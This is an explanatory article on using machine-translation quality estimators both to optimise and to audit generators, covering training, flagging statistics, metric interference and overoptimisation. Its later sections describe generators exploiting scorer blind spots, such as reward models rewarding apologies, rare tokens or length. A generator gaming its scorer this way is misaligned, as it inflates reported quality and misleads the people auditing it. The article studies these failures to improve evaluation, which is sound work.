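# Using the same quality estimator to optimise and to audit a generator

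## What a quality estimator is and where it is used

A quality estimator is a model that grades another model's output without comparing it to a correct answer. In machine translation, it takes a source sentence and a translation and returns a score. Developers use these scores to audit a system, which is meant to show how good its outputs are, and to optimise it, by choosing what it trains on or which of its drafts the user sees. Using the same estimator for both makes the audit less reliable, because a system optimised for the estimator's scores will usually score well whether or not people think the translations have improved.

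The generator is the model being evaluated, and a scorer is any automatic system that evaluates its outputs. A reference-based metric is a scorer that compares outputs with a reference, which is a correct answer written by a human. A quality estimator is a scorer that doesn't use a reference.

### One sentence, three scores

A machine translation system translated the English sentence "All collards, kale, chard is transplanted." into German as "Alle Kohlköpfe, Grünkohl, Schmalz sind verpflanzt", which means that all cabbages, kale and lard are transplanted. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) reports that a human annotator gave this translation a score of 17 out of 100.

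A reference-based metric, by contrast, needs a second German version by a human translator, who would presumably have written "Mangold" for chard. The metric compares the two German texts and lowers the score where they differ, so it penalises the system for "Schmalz" but also for harmless differences in wording.

A quality estimator for machine translation receives only the source text and its machine translation. If a system translates the English "chard" into German as "Schmalz" (lard), the estimator has no reference translation with the correct word, "Mangold", to compare it with. It can only recognise the error from what it learned in training.

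*Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) argues that a quality estimator is more than a fallback for when there is no reference, because a translation has to be faithful to its source rather than to another translation. The paper also argues that a reference can settle questions the source leaves open. In its example, "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", the English does not reveal whose proposal it was. A reference may pick one of the two men, and a system that picks the other then loses points unfairly.

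They also tested COMET, a widely used metric that receives the source, translation and reference together. They kept a good translation and replaced either its source or its reference with an unrelated one. For German into English, the wrong reference cut the average score from 0.89 to 0.43, while the wrong source cut it only to 0.85. In practice, COMET mostly compares the translation with the reference. References are still useful. At the 2025 contest for evaluation systems, reference-based baselines beat large language models at scoring single segments (sentences or short paragraphs), according to the *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025).

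### How people score translations

That contest is part of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which collects most of the public human scores in the field. Trained scorers learn from these scores, so how people produce them matters.

In direct assessment, which WMT made its official method in 2017, a rater gives each translation a score from 0 to 100. This is quick and cheap, and most of the raters are not experts. Scores vary a lot between raters. Raters also tend to favour fluency, as Kocmi and colleagues note, so a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning can score too high.

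Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, demands more work. Trained annotators mark every error, assign it to a category and grade it as minor or major, and a formula does the rest:

score = −5 × (number of major errors) − 1 × (number of minor errors)

If the cabbages and the lard both count as major errors, the German sentence gets −10. (Some datasets drop the minus sign, so that lower is better.) The formula ignores length, so repeating the sentence and its translation lowers the score to −20, although the translation is no worse. MQM can also cost up to ten times as much per segment as direct assessment. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) supports the extra expense. It released MQM annotations of more than 100,000 segments, made by professional translators who could see the whole document. Crowd workers' ratings correlated poorly with these annotations, which cast doubt on conclusions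 that earlier studies had drawn from crowd ratings.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a compromise in which the annotator marks each faulty stretch as minor or major, without categorising it, and then gives an overall score from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view. The 17 for the lard sentence is an ESA score. Kocmi and colleagues tried ESA on English–German translations from the 2023 contest. ESA and a fresh round of MQM each agreed with the contest's own MQM results about which system was better in 94.9% of system pairs.

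The newest variant, *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), shows the annotator several translations of the same text side by side. It also adds descriptions to the scale, where 85 and above means that the translation conveys the full meaning and needs little or no proofreading. When annotators saw three translations instead of one, they took 54 seconds per segment rather than 78, and the average gap between two annotators' scores fell from 20 points to 17.

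Seventeen points is still a lot on a scale of 100. MQM has a similar problem. In the study by Kocmi and colleagues, the second MQM team marked 0.53 errors per segment, while the original team had marked 3.37. Human scores are the best standard available, but they are only approximate.

### How an estimator learns from those scores

Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *CometKiwi*, describe a typical recipe. They began with a model that had already learned from text in many languages, such as XLM-R. They joined the source and the translation into one string and passed it through the model, which turns every piece of the string into a vector. A small extra network maps the vector at the first position to a single number, ŷ. Training compares ŷ with the human score y and adjusts the weights so as to shrink the squared error:

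L = ½ (y − ŷ)²

This is ordinary regression with a very large model. The developers trained COMETKiwi, one of the best-known quality estimators, first on 657,000 direct-assessment scores from the WMT contests of 2017 to 2019, in 24 language pairs, and then on smaller sets that included MQM annotations from 2020 and 2021. The model received reference translations in the first stage but not in the second.

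Google's MetricX uses the same approach with different components. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) started from the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open language model, and trained it first on direct-assessment scores and then on a mixture of those and MQM scores. Only some of the second-stage examples included a reference, so the same model can serve as a reference-based metric or as a quality estimator. They also added artificial bad translations, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because real contest entries contain too few of them.

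A regression model learns from translations that actual systems produced, and this data doesn't determine how it will score output unlike those translations. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave COMETKiwi empty lines in place of English translations of German text. The empty lines averaged 0.54, against 0.79 for a real system. In 8 of 550 cases, the empty line scored higher than the real translation of the same sentence. A blind spot is a kind of bad output that gets a high score, and a trained scorer's blind spots depend a good deal on what its training data left out.

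A second, newer way to get an estimator is to ask a general language model for a grade. Such a model judge does not need to be trained to predict human scores. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, quotes results from the 2026 WMT contest in which a prompted Gemini 3.6 Flash reached an average correlation of 0.830 with human scores, compared with 0.575 for COMETKiwi.

### Which scorers are related

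Seven trained or untrained metrics turn up again and again in research on translation.

| Scorer | Needs a reference? | How it scores |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Yes | Overlap of word sequences with the reference |
| chrF | Yes | Overlap of character sequences with the reference |
| BLEURT | Yes | Neural model trained to compare output and reference |
| COMET | Yes, and the source | Multilingual model trained by regression on human scores |
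| COMETKiwi | No | COMET's method of training, without the reference |
| xCOMET | Optional | A member of the COMET family that also marks error spans |
| MetricX | Optional | Google's regression model, with and without reference |

BLEU and chrF are fixed formulas that involve no training. COMET, COMETKiwi and xCOMET are closely related trained models, developed largely by the same people at the translation company Unbabel and at Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon. COMETKiwi combines COMET's training method with the architecture of OpenKiwi, an older quality estimation toolkit. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) presents the next generation, which builds on COMETKiwi.

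MetricX comes from a different company than COMETKiwi and uses different base models, mT5 up to 2024 and Gemma 3 since, but the human ratings used to train the two are much the same. MetricX-25 was trained on direct assessments from 2015 to 2023 and MQM annotations from 2020 to 2023, which cover all the WMT years used to train COMETKiwi. If raters in those years scored fluent sentences too generously, both scorers may do the same. Training data certainly affect a scorer's results. When Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET without the lowest-rated quarter of its English–German examples, its average score for the same set of German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790.

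Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, computed rank correlations between different metrics' scores for English–Chinese translations of the same sentence. BLEU and chrF are nearly interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.94, while COMET and BLEURT correlate at 0.75. COMETKiwi correlates more strongly with another laboratory's metric, MetricX in its reference-free mode (0.62), than with COMET (0.56) or reference-free xCOMET (0.50), which belong to the same family as COMETKiwi. The fact that two metrics come from different laboratories is therefore weak evidence that they are independent.

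Some of the agreement in these figures is harmless, because two scorers that both track quality well will agree with each other. The dangerous part is correlated error, the tendency of both scorers to be wrong about the same outputs in the same direction. Separating it from the rest of the agreement requires human scores for those outputs.

### Where a scorer enters a generator's life

The first stage of development where a quality estimator can be used is selecting the training data. Translation models learn from pairs of sentences, and a large collection contains both good and bad pairs. A developer can score the pairs with an estimator and keep only those with the highest scores. In one experiment, Pombal and colleagues kept 80,000 pairs out of 10 million.

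After a generator's basic training, a quality estimator's scores can replace human preferences in further training. The generator produces several translations of a sentence, the scores determine which one is preferred and which is rejected, and training makes the preferred translation more likely relative to the rejected one. Direct Quality Optimization, described in a paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, does this with a pretrained quality estimator. Developers can also use the score directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For chat models, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a scorer trained on people's choices between outputs.

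A scorer can also change what users read without changing the generator's weights. In best-of-N selection, or re-ranking, the generator produces a pool of candidates, the estimator scores each, and the system delivers the best. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding applies a reference-based metric without a reference by treating the other candidates as references and keeping the candidate that scores best against them on average. Language models can also judge the candidates. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had them compare candidates in pairs and picked the winner of a round-robin vote.

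Quality estimators are also used to audit generators. An evaluator can rank systems by comparing their average scores on a test set. A company can flag single outputs by sending everything that scores below a threshold to a human reviewer. WMT (2026) made flagging a separate contest, in which entrants label segments as error-free or not, without references. A segment counts as error-free if the human annotator marked no errors in it and gave it a score of at least 85. The organisers expect such a detector to be useful for deciding what can be released without human intervention and for filtering the training data of language models.

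Developers openly use the same quality estimators to optimise their systems and to evaluate them. *Hy-MT3* calls for an evaluation method "both to measure progress and to guide model development". The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which is based on automatic metrics, opens with a warning that it may favour systems that re-rank their candidates with a quality estimator or use minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding.

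### Metric interference

Goodhart's law, a saying named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Pombal and colleagues give the version that concerns scorers a name, metric interference, and a definition. They write ordinary evaluation as

q = M(x, h(x), r)

Here x is the source sentence, h is the generator and h(x) its translation, r is the reference, and M is the scorer, which returns the estimated quality q. A quality estimator simply leaves out r. In this formula the translation h(x) owes nothing to M. Under interference that is no longer so:

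q = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

The added M′ is a scorer that helped to determine the translation. It may be M itself, in which case M is used to score a translation it helped to select, or it may be a different scorer related to M. Many developers know not to report the metric they optimised, so they report another one. This works only if the two scorers have nothing in common beyond their agreement with human judgment. Pombal and colleagues call any further correlation between scorers spurious, and they doubt that translation metrics are free of it because most share training data and architecture.

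Interference is direct when the scorer picks among finished outputs, as in best-of-N selection and MBR. It is indirect when the scorer affects the generator's weights, θ, through filtered data, preference pairs or rewards; the translation is then h(x; θ(M′)). Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort evaluation more, and in their experiments MBR did distort it more than data filtering. They did not test preference training or rewards, so the ordering is known to hold only for MBR and data filtering.

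Indirect interference is harder to undo than direct interference. When the interference is direct, an evaluator with access to the system can switch off the selection step and compare the generator's outputs with and without it. When a generator was trained on filtered data, there may be no version trained on unfiltered data to compare it with, and training one can be too expensive.

When a language model is the judge, the scorer and the generator can be the same model. *Hy-MT3* ranks translation systems by the average of two judges, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in thinking mode is also one of the ranked systems, and it comes first. It comes fourth when GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, is the judge and the prompt is different. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash may score its own translations too generously, or the first pair of judges may be more accurate, and the two rankings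 alone are not enough to tell which.

The definition also assumes that the reference r is clean. WMT (2026) announced that any references in this year's score-prediction task would be machine translations either post-edited by people or selected and reviewed by an automatic process. If a scorer related to M selected the references, it has influenced q by a second route, which can happen even when the generator's developers never used a scorer.

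## Can a separate estimator flag the poor outputs of a larger generator?

Metric interference can spoil an audit only if the audit would work without it. The simplest case to test is a generator that has not been trained, filtered or re-ranked with the estimator, so the estimator scores only its finished outputs. The estimator is often much smaller than the generator and is used to flag poor outputs so that people don't have to read everything.

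### From a score to a flag

The estimator scores every output. The developer then chooses a threshold, ideally using a sample that people have also scored, and flags every output that scores below it. A human reviewer reads the flagged outputs and corrects or rejects the bad ones, while the unflagged outputs are released without review.

Recall is the share of bad outputs that the estimator flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are bad. A higher threshold raises recall but also the false-alarm rate.

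Suppose a generator produces 10,000 translations, 300 of which are bad, and the estimator has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 240 of the bad translations and 970 of the 9,700 good ones. The reviewer therefore gets 1,210 translations, of which only about one in five is bad. The other 60 bad translations go out unread.

Precision is this low because good translations outnumber bad ones by 32 to 1. If π is the share of outputs that are bad (the base rate), r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then

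precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The same estimator, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, gives very different results for better and worse generators:

| Bad outputs among 10,000 | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2,400 | 700 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 300 | 240 | 970 | 20% |
| 50 | 40 | 995 | 4% |

Improving the generator therefore makes each flag less reliable, even if the estimator is as good as before. For half the flags to be right when 3% of outputs are bad, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 2.5% without losing recall.

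Flagging can still be worthwhile. A reviewer who read 1,210 randomly chosen translations would find about 36 bad ones, compared with 240 among the flagged ones.

A company may also want to know how many of its outputs are bad, and here the raw number of flags is misleading, since the estimator flags 12.1% of outputs when only 3% are bad. Anyone who knows r and f can correct for this:

share bad = (share flagged − f) / (r − f) = (0.121 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.03

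The correction is sensitive to small errors in the measured false-alarm rate. If the developer had measured that rate as 9% instead of 10%, the same flags would have implied that 4.4% of outputs were bad. The correction also assumes that recall is the same as it was on the human-scored sample, but optimising against the estimator can change it.

### Why a smaller model can catch a larger one

Checking a translation can be easier than writing one. A generator has to produce "Mangold" to translate "chard" into German, but an estimator can catch the mistake in the sentence about cabbages and lard just by recognising that "Schmalz" is not a vegetable. Missing clauses and output in the wrong language are also easier to notice than to fix.

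It also helps if the two models make different errors. A generator that wrote "Schmalz" presumably gave that word a high probability, and a copy of the same model would probably do so again when checking it. A different model trained on thousands of human-marked errors may not.

Neither advantage helps when spotting the error requires knowledge the estimator has never learned. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations*, give an example from Chinese social media, where the word for "metre" is slang for money. A literal translation turns a customer's question about how much something cost into one about how many metres of it the seller bought. XCOMET scores this translation 0.880.

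In a test of 1,444 Chinese–English translations by several large language models, people scored each translation from 0 to 3. XCOMET rated the severely flawed translations higher than the error-free ones, with averages of 0.743 and 0.568. COMETKiwi did too, but by less, with averages of 0.569 and 0.532. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to literal translations, which follow the source's wording but lose its meaning. Half of the set was low quality by design, and low-quality translations that XCOMET scored above 0.7 made up 29% of the whole set. Flagging everything that scored 0.7 or below would therefore have caught only about 41% of the bad translations.

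A larger estimator does not necessarily solve this. On the same test, Qwen3-235B, a general language model with 235 billion parameters, matched the exact human score 31.7% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, which Qiu and colleagues trained on 13,128 scored translations of the same kind, reached 45.2%. They argue that the larger model lacks cultural knowledge rather than reasoning ability. To support this, they gave the 8-billion-parameter model without that training short notes explaining the slang, and its exact matches rose from 31.6% to 44.4%. That experiment may overstate the effect, because in their method another model sees the human score when writing such notes, and the notes could reveal it.

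Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, report a similar result for English–Malayalam, a language pair with very little data for training estimators. They trained models of at most 4 billion parameters on 4,000 translations with human scores and short remarks about the errors, and these models outperformed both larger language models and the leading conventional estimators. This is good evidence that a small estimator can outperform a large one. But the translations came from IndicTrans2, a specialised system for Indian languages, so the study provides little evidence about whether a small estimator can flag a large generator's poor outputs.

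### How accurate estimators are

The largest public test is the 2025 WMT evaluation contest. According to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, it compared 48 scorers on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems per pair. The generators included small open-weight models, commercial services and large general-purpose models. The organisers did not break down the results by generator size, so the contest can't isolate the effect of a small estimator judging a large generator.

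Segment accuracy measures how often the scorer agreed with a human about which of two translations of the same source was better, or whether they were equally good. System accuracy uses average scores, and is high when the scorer's ratings and the human ratings give similar certainty about which of two systems is better. The figures below are averages for the 14 language pairs that had references.

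| Scorer | Parameters | What it receives | Segment accuracy | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | None | Output, reference | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | 12 billion | Source, output, reference | 0.539 | 0.727 |
| MetricX-25, without reference | 12 billion | Source, output | 0.524 | 0.681 |
| Sentinel-cand | About half a billion | Output only | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| GPT-4.1 | Undisclosed | Source, output | 0.489 | 0.849 |
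| COMETKiwi | About half a billion | Source, output | 0.484 | 0.526 |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | Source, output | 0.368 | 0.790 |

The segment figures are low. One scorer in the contest receives only the source, so it gives every translation of that source the same score. It reached 0.193, presumably because people rated about a fifth of the pairs as ties. If so, picking the better translation at random in every pair would score about 0.40. Qwen3 scored lower than that, probably because it gives many translations the same round number.

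GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 are much better at comparing systems than at flagging poor outputs. Random errors cancel out when a scorer averages over many segments, but flagging relies on the score of a single output.

Sentinel-cand never receives the source, so it cannot check whether a translation is faithful. It still did slightly better than COMETKiwi, which suggests that COMETKiwi made little use of the source in this contest. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) seems to point the other way. It separated human-marked errors of meaning from errors of fluency and found that popular metrics, including quality estimators, generally track meaning more closely than fluency. But in its data, the system that was better on meaning was also better on fluency in about 70% of comparisons. A scorer can therefore appear to track meaning while partly tracking fluency, which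 fails when a strong generator produces a fluent mistranslation.

Some of the generators in the contest had been tuned on automatic metrics, so the organisers repeated the system comparison with only those very unlikely to have been tuned this way, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. These are the closest available match to a large generator that nobody has optimised against the estimator. The system accuracy of MetricX-25 without references rose from 0.681 to 0.747, while COMETKiwi's rose only from 0.526 to 0.551 and GPT-4.1's barely changed, from 0.849 to 0.840. The scorer given only the source gets 0.495 on the same systems, so COMETKiwi ranked them little better than chance.

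These results may be worse than an ordinary user would see, because the organisers chose source texts for their difficulty and used paragraph-length segments. But generators make more errors on hard texts, so an estimator that works only on easy texts has fewer errors to flag.

### Gross errors

Flagging should work best on the worst outputs. The WMT25 *Findings* test this, counting a translation as catastrophic if a human scored it below 10 out of 100. For each scorer, the organisers chose the threshold that gave the highest F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. They chose it on the test data itself, so the results are a best case. They applied the same procedure to a second human's scores.

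| Translation from English into | Second human | GPT-4.1 | COMETKiwi | Scorer that receives only the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% | 84% | 76% |
| Serbian | 86% | 74% | 55% | 8% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 39% | 58% | 18% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% | 41% | 26% |
| Estonian | 24% | 23% | 14% | 14% |
| Russian | 13% | 15% | 13% | 13% |

The last column shows how much of each result comes from the base rate. A scorer that flags everything has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of catastrophic outputs. If that share is 61%, its F1 is 76%. For Arabic, a scorer that ignores the translation also reaches 76%, so COMETKiwi's 84% is less impressive than its 58% for Bhojpuri. In Russian, catastrophic translations are apparently so rare and so subjective that a second human does no better than a scorer that can't see the translation.

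Estimators helped somewhat in Serbian and Bhojpuri, but they fell well short of the second human. Many of the failures were easy to see, such as systems writing Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic, or a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri. Yet an automatic filter run before the human evaluation had flagged no major problem with these systems. A few lines of code that check the alphabet would have caught the Serbian failures without any estimator.

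A hallucinated translation is text with little or no basis in the source. The contest's closest evidence on detecting hallucinations comes from English–Maasai, where annotators often marked a whole segment as an error and the marked text was frequently hallucinated. In a separate task, scorers had to mark the same stretches of text as the annotators. The best entry was GemSpanEval, a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 that Google trained to mark errors. Its character-level F1 for Maasai was 35%, compared with 17% for XCOMET-XXL (10.7 billion parameters) and 93% for the second human. The estimators missed much of what would have been obvious to a Maasai speaker, perhaps because their training data contained so little Maasai.

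Across all 16 language pairs, 28% of the characters GemSpanEval marked were errors, and it found 11% of the erroneous characters. An entry that used OpenAI's reasoning models found 20%, but only 10% of what it marked was right. On the pairs with two annotations, the second human scored 47% and 48% on the same two measures. People also disagree a lot when errors are small, and in English–Chinese the second human's F1 was only 12%. A reviewer should therefore read the whole of any segment these systems flag, not only the marked part.

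### Longer outputs look worse

An estimator can rank translations of one sentence well but still be unreliable for flagging, which needs a single threshold that works for every source sentence. Length is one reason a single threshold may fail.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, joined up to five consecutive segments from the same document, using carefully edited human translations into 10 languages. They assumed that the translations had no errors, so long and short passages should score the same. All six estimators they tested scored five-segment passages lower than single segments in every language. On a 100-point scale, scores fell by 1.5 to 5.6 points for COMETKiwi, 4.0 to 8.0 for an earlier version of MetricX, and up to 13.5 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 that marks errors. A minor error lowers the score by 4 points. A long, correct passage can therefore get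 the same score as a short one with a minor error or two, and a fixed threshold will produce more false alarms among long outputs.

Part of the drop may reflect real errors, since a longer passage has more room for them. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), which used translations from the same collection, describes them as high in quality but not free of errors. Zhang and colleagues argue that occasional imperfections would cause a much smaller drop than the one they measured. They also found a plausible cause in MetricX's training data, which contains few long translations without errors. When they adjusted for length during training, the predicted scores came back into line with the human ones.

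Length has a different effect when the source stays the same. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,759 pairs of translations that differed in length but that two professional annotators had judged equal in quality. MetricX gave the shorter translation the better score in 56% of pairs translated from English and 52% of pairs translated into English. COMETKiwi did so in 50% and 60%, respectively. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the longer translation the better score in almost 60% of cases. A developer can allow for source length by setting separate thresholds for short and long texts. The bias between translations of the same source is harder to remove because its direction depends on the estimator.

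### What a reference adds

A reference could supply knowledge that an estimator lacks, such as the fact that the customer on Chinese social media was asking about a price. At the 2025 contest, a reference raised the segment accuracy of MetricX-25 from 0.524 to 0.539 and that of TASER, a judge built on OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, from 0.499 to 0.549. On the 2024 contest data, Juraska and colleagues ran a single MetricX-25 model with and without references. The reference added 0.6 points for English–German and 1.1 for Japanese–Chinese but subtracted 0.2 for English–Spanish.

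These gains depend on good references, and human references no longer reliably beat the best machine translations. Kim and colleagues looked at the WMT campaigns in which professional annotators marked errors in both the human references and the machine translations. A human reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one marked error.

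They then tested how a flawed reference affects a metric. The 2024 English–German data has two human references, so they scored one as if it were a system's output and used the other as the reference. They kept only segments in which the translation under test had no marked errors. chrF's correlation with human scores was 0.14 when the reference had no marked errors either, and −0.16 when it did. XCOMET's correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.25, but the correlation for COMETKiwi, which doesn't use the reference, fell by just as much. The segments with flawed references were therefore probably harder to judge, and the flaws themselves may have done XCOMET little harm.

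*REBEAL* also reports an experiment in which Kim and colleagues inserted errors into the references, but its most striking result is the least convincing. They asked GPT-5.5 to replace names in a reference with other names, then scored the same translation against both versions. XCOMET gave a higher score with the wrong name in 27% of cases, and in 38% when there were few names to replace. But chrF rose by an average of 43 points out of 100, and replacing a name can't plausibly make a reference share that many more characters with a translation. GPT-5.5 may also have rewritten the rest of the sentence in wording closer to machine translation, which would have affected the other metrics too.

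Kim and colleagues tried to detect wrong references from the gap between XCOMET's scores with and without the reference. This worked for references with large and obvious faults, but for wrong names it was no better than chance. If the finding about names holds up, comparing the two scores won't solve the problem. Whether or not it does, a reference with errors is a poor standard for checking an estimator's flags, so the check needs human scores of the outputs themselves.

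### Weak verifiers beyond translation

In mathematics and science, researchers usually call the scorer a verifier and use it to judge whether an answer is correct. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a method for combining many unreliable verifiers into a better one. The generator was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and the verifiers were reward models and model judges no larger than that. Because few human labels are available, Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy largely from how the verifiers agree and disagree, and it gives more weight to the better ones.

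The generator produced many answers to each question and Weaver picked one. The chosen answers were right 87.7% of the time on average, about as often as those of o3-mini, a much stronger OpenAI model. The researchers then trained a verifier with 400 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the generator, to reproduce Weaver's scores. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy.

The small verifier was trained from a good teacher, though, and the questions had definite answers. Weaver's task was also easier than flagging, because it only has to pick a correct answer from many, not decide whether a single answer is good enough. And because its weights rely on agreement between verifiers, it may give too much weight to verifiers that make the same mistakes.

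### Triage, ranking and certification

The evidence best supports using estimators for triage, which means deciding what a person should read first. Triage can work despite false alarms, which a reviewer can dismiss, and without finding every error. Estimators are most useful for this when gross errors are fairly common and the estimator has learned the language well.

Ranking candidates for the same source requires no threshold and removes the effect of source length. But a good generator's candidates tend to be close in quality, so the estimator has to detect smaller differences. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal et al., 2024) showed that a metric can correlate well with human scores over a mixture of good and bad translations and still be insensitive to differences between translations of the same source. The problem was worst when all the alternatives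 were good. Segment accuracies from the 2025 contest show that newer estimators haven't overcome it.

Certifying outputs is harder still, because it means claiming that unflagged outputs have no errors. Agrawal and colleagues also tested metrics on translations in which annotators had marked no errors, and found that the metrics often scored these too low or flawed translations too high. The main measure in WMT's 2026 contest for detecting error-free segments is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares yes-or-no predictions with human labels. The organisers chose it because they expect one label to be much more common than the other. A baseline that calls every segment faulty could be right most of the time but gets no credit under this measure.

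Certification also raises the base rate of bad outputs, because even a minor error now makes an output bad. In the illustrative example, 60 of the 8,790 unflagged translations were bad, or 0.7%. Suppose that 4,000 of the 10,000 translations contain some error, a rate within the range Kim and colleagues found for human references. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the estimator would leave 6,200 translations unflagged, and 800 of them, or 13%, would contain an error. The real figure would probably be higher, because a recall of 80% is optimistic for minor errors.

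## Why a score stops tracking quality once outputs are chosen by it

An estimator's recall and false-alarm rate describe its performance on the outputs on which the developer measured them. Once the developer picks outputs by their scores, or trains the generator to score higher, the estimator overrates a larger share of the outputs. Part of this effect is statistical and would occur with any imperfect scorer.

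### The highest score is partly luck

Suppose a generator produces 20 translations of a sentence and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. That translation is probably better than average, but the estimator has probably also overrated it, because a scoring error in a translation's favour helps it reach the top just as quality does. For the same reason, the pupil with the best mark on one test tends to get a lower mark on the next.

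A simple model shows how much of the winner's score is luck. It treats the score s₁ as the sum of true quality q and an error e₁. A second scorer, which the developer uses only for the audit, rates the same translations with an error of its own:

s₁ = q + e₁

s₂ = q + e₂

Quality and both errors follow normal distributions. Quality has variance vq. Each error has mean zero and variance ve, and neither depends on quality. The two errors have correlation ρ, which is zero if the scorers make unrelated mistakes and one if they make identical ones.

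The scores s₁ then have a variance of vq + ve. Let m be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, so that the best of n candidates scores on average m standard deviations above the mean. Picking by s₁ therefore raises s₁ by

m · √(vq + ve)

Only part of this is quality. Each extra point of s₁ brings on average vq / (vq + ve) points of quality, because that is quality's share of the variance in s₁, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. True quality therefore rises by

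m · vq / √(vq + ve)

The covariance of s₂ with s₁ is vq + ρ · ve, since the two scores have all of the quality in common but only some of the error. By the same reasoning, the audit score rises by

m · (vq + ρ · ve) / √(vq + ve)

For 20 candidates, m is about 1.87. If vq and ve are both 1 and ρ is 0.5, s₁ rises by 2.64, s₂ by 1.98 and true quality by 1.32. The first scorer therefore overstates the improvement by 1.32 points, and the second by half as much, 0.66. In general, using a related second scorer leaves a fraction ρ of the overstatement, whatever the number of candidates.

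This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival system that doesn't select its outputs produces translations 1.6 points better than the first system's were before selection. People would prefer the rival, by 1.6 to 1.32, but the second scorer would rate the first system higher, by 1.98 to 1.6. Checking that scorer against human ratings of unselected translations would have shown no bias, because its errors average zero there.

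The evaluator also cannot infer ρ from the correlation between the two scores. That correlation is 0.75 here, but it would also be 0.75 with uncorrelated errors (ρ = 0) if the variance of quality were three times the variance of each score's error.

Selection also makes individual scores less informative. In the example, the correlation between s₁ and true quality is 0.71 across all candidates but, if all the sentences are equally hard, only 0.46 across the winners of many such contests. The winners' scores are all high and vary less than those of the full set of candidates, so luck accounts for more of the remaining variation in quality. A developer who sets a threshold on ordinary outputs and applies it to selected ones should expect less accurate flags, even though the estimator is the same.

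### When more selection makes outputs worse

In this model, true quality always rises with the number of candidates, but more slowly than the score. Overoptimisation, the stage at which the score still rises but true quality falls, can occur only if the scorer's errors depend on the kind of output being scored.

A blind spot is the simplest case. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 has a flaw that the estimator rewards so heavily that the candidate always wins. The flawed candidate's true quality is 4 points below average, and everything else is as before.

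| Candidates | Chance that at least one has the flaw | Gain in true quality without the blind spot | Gain in true quality with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 1.32 | 1.22 |
| 50 | 5% | 1.59 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.77 | 1.22 |
| 200 | 18% | 1.94 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | −1.69 |

Quality peaks at around 50 candidates. With 1,000, the developer would do better to pick at random, even though the score is higher than ever. An ordinary test of the estimator's accuracy would probably not have given any warning, because a random sample of 500 outputs would more likely than not contain no example of the flaw.

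Trained scorers have blind spots like this. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions generators that repeat rare tokens (pieces of words) because a quirk of the reward model's training raises the score. Gao and colleagues give a more ordinary example, in which longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data. The reward model may then learn that length is good, and a generator that maximises the score will keep writing longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

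Occasional very large errors can also cause trouble. Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, such as stock market losses, than in a normal one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed and independent of quality, the average quality of outputs above a score threshold eventually returns to the level of unselected outputs as the threshold rises. The highest scores then come from enormous errors, which are as likely to occur on a mediocre output as on a good one. Heavy tails alone can erase all the gains from milder selection, but they don't push quality below its starting level, as a blind spot full of bad outputs can.

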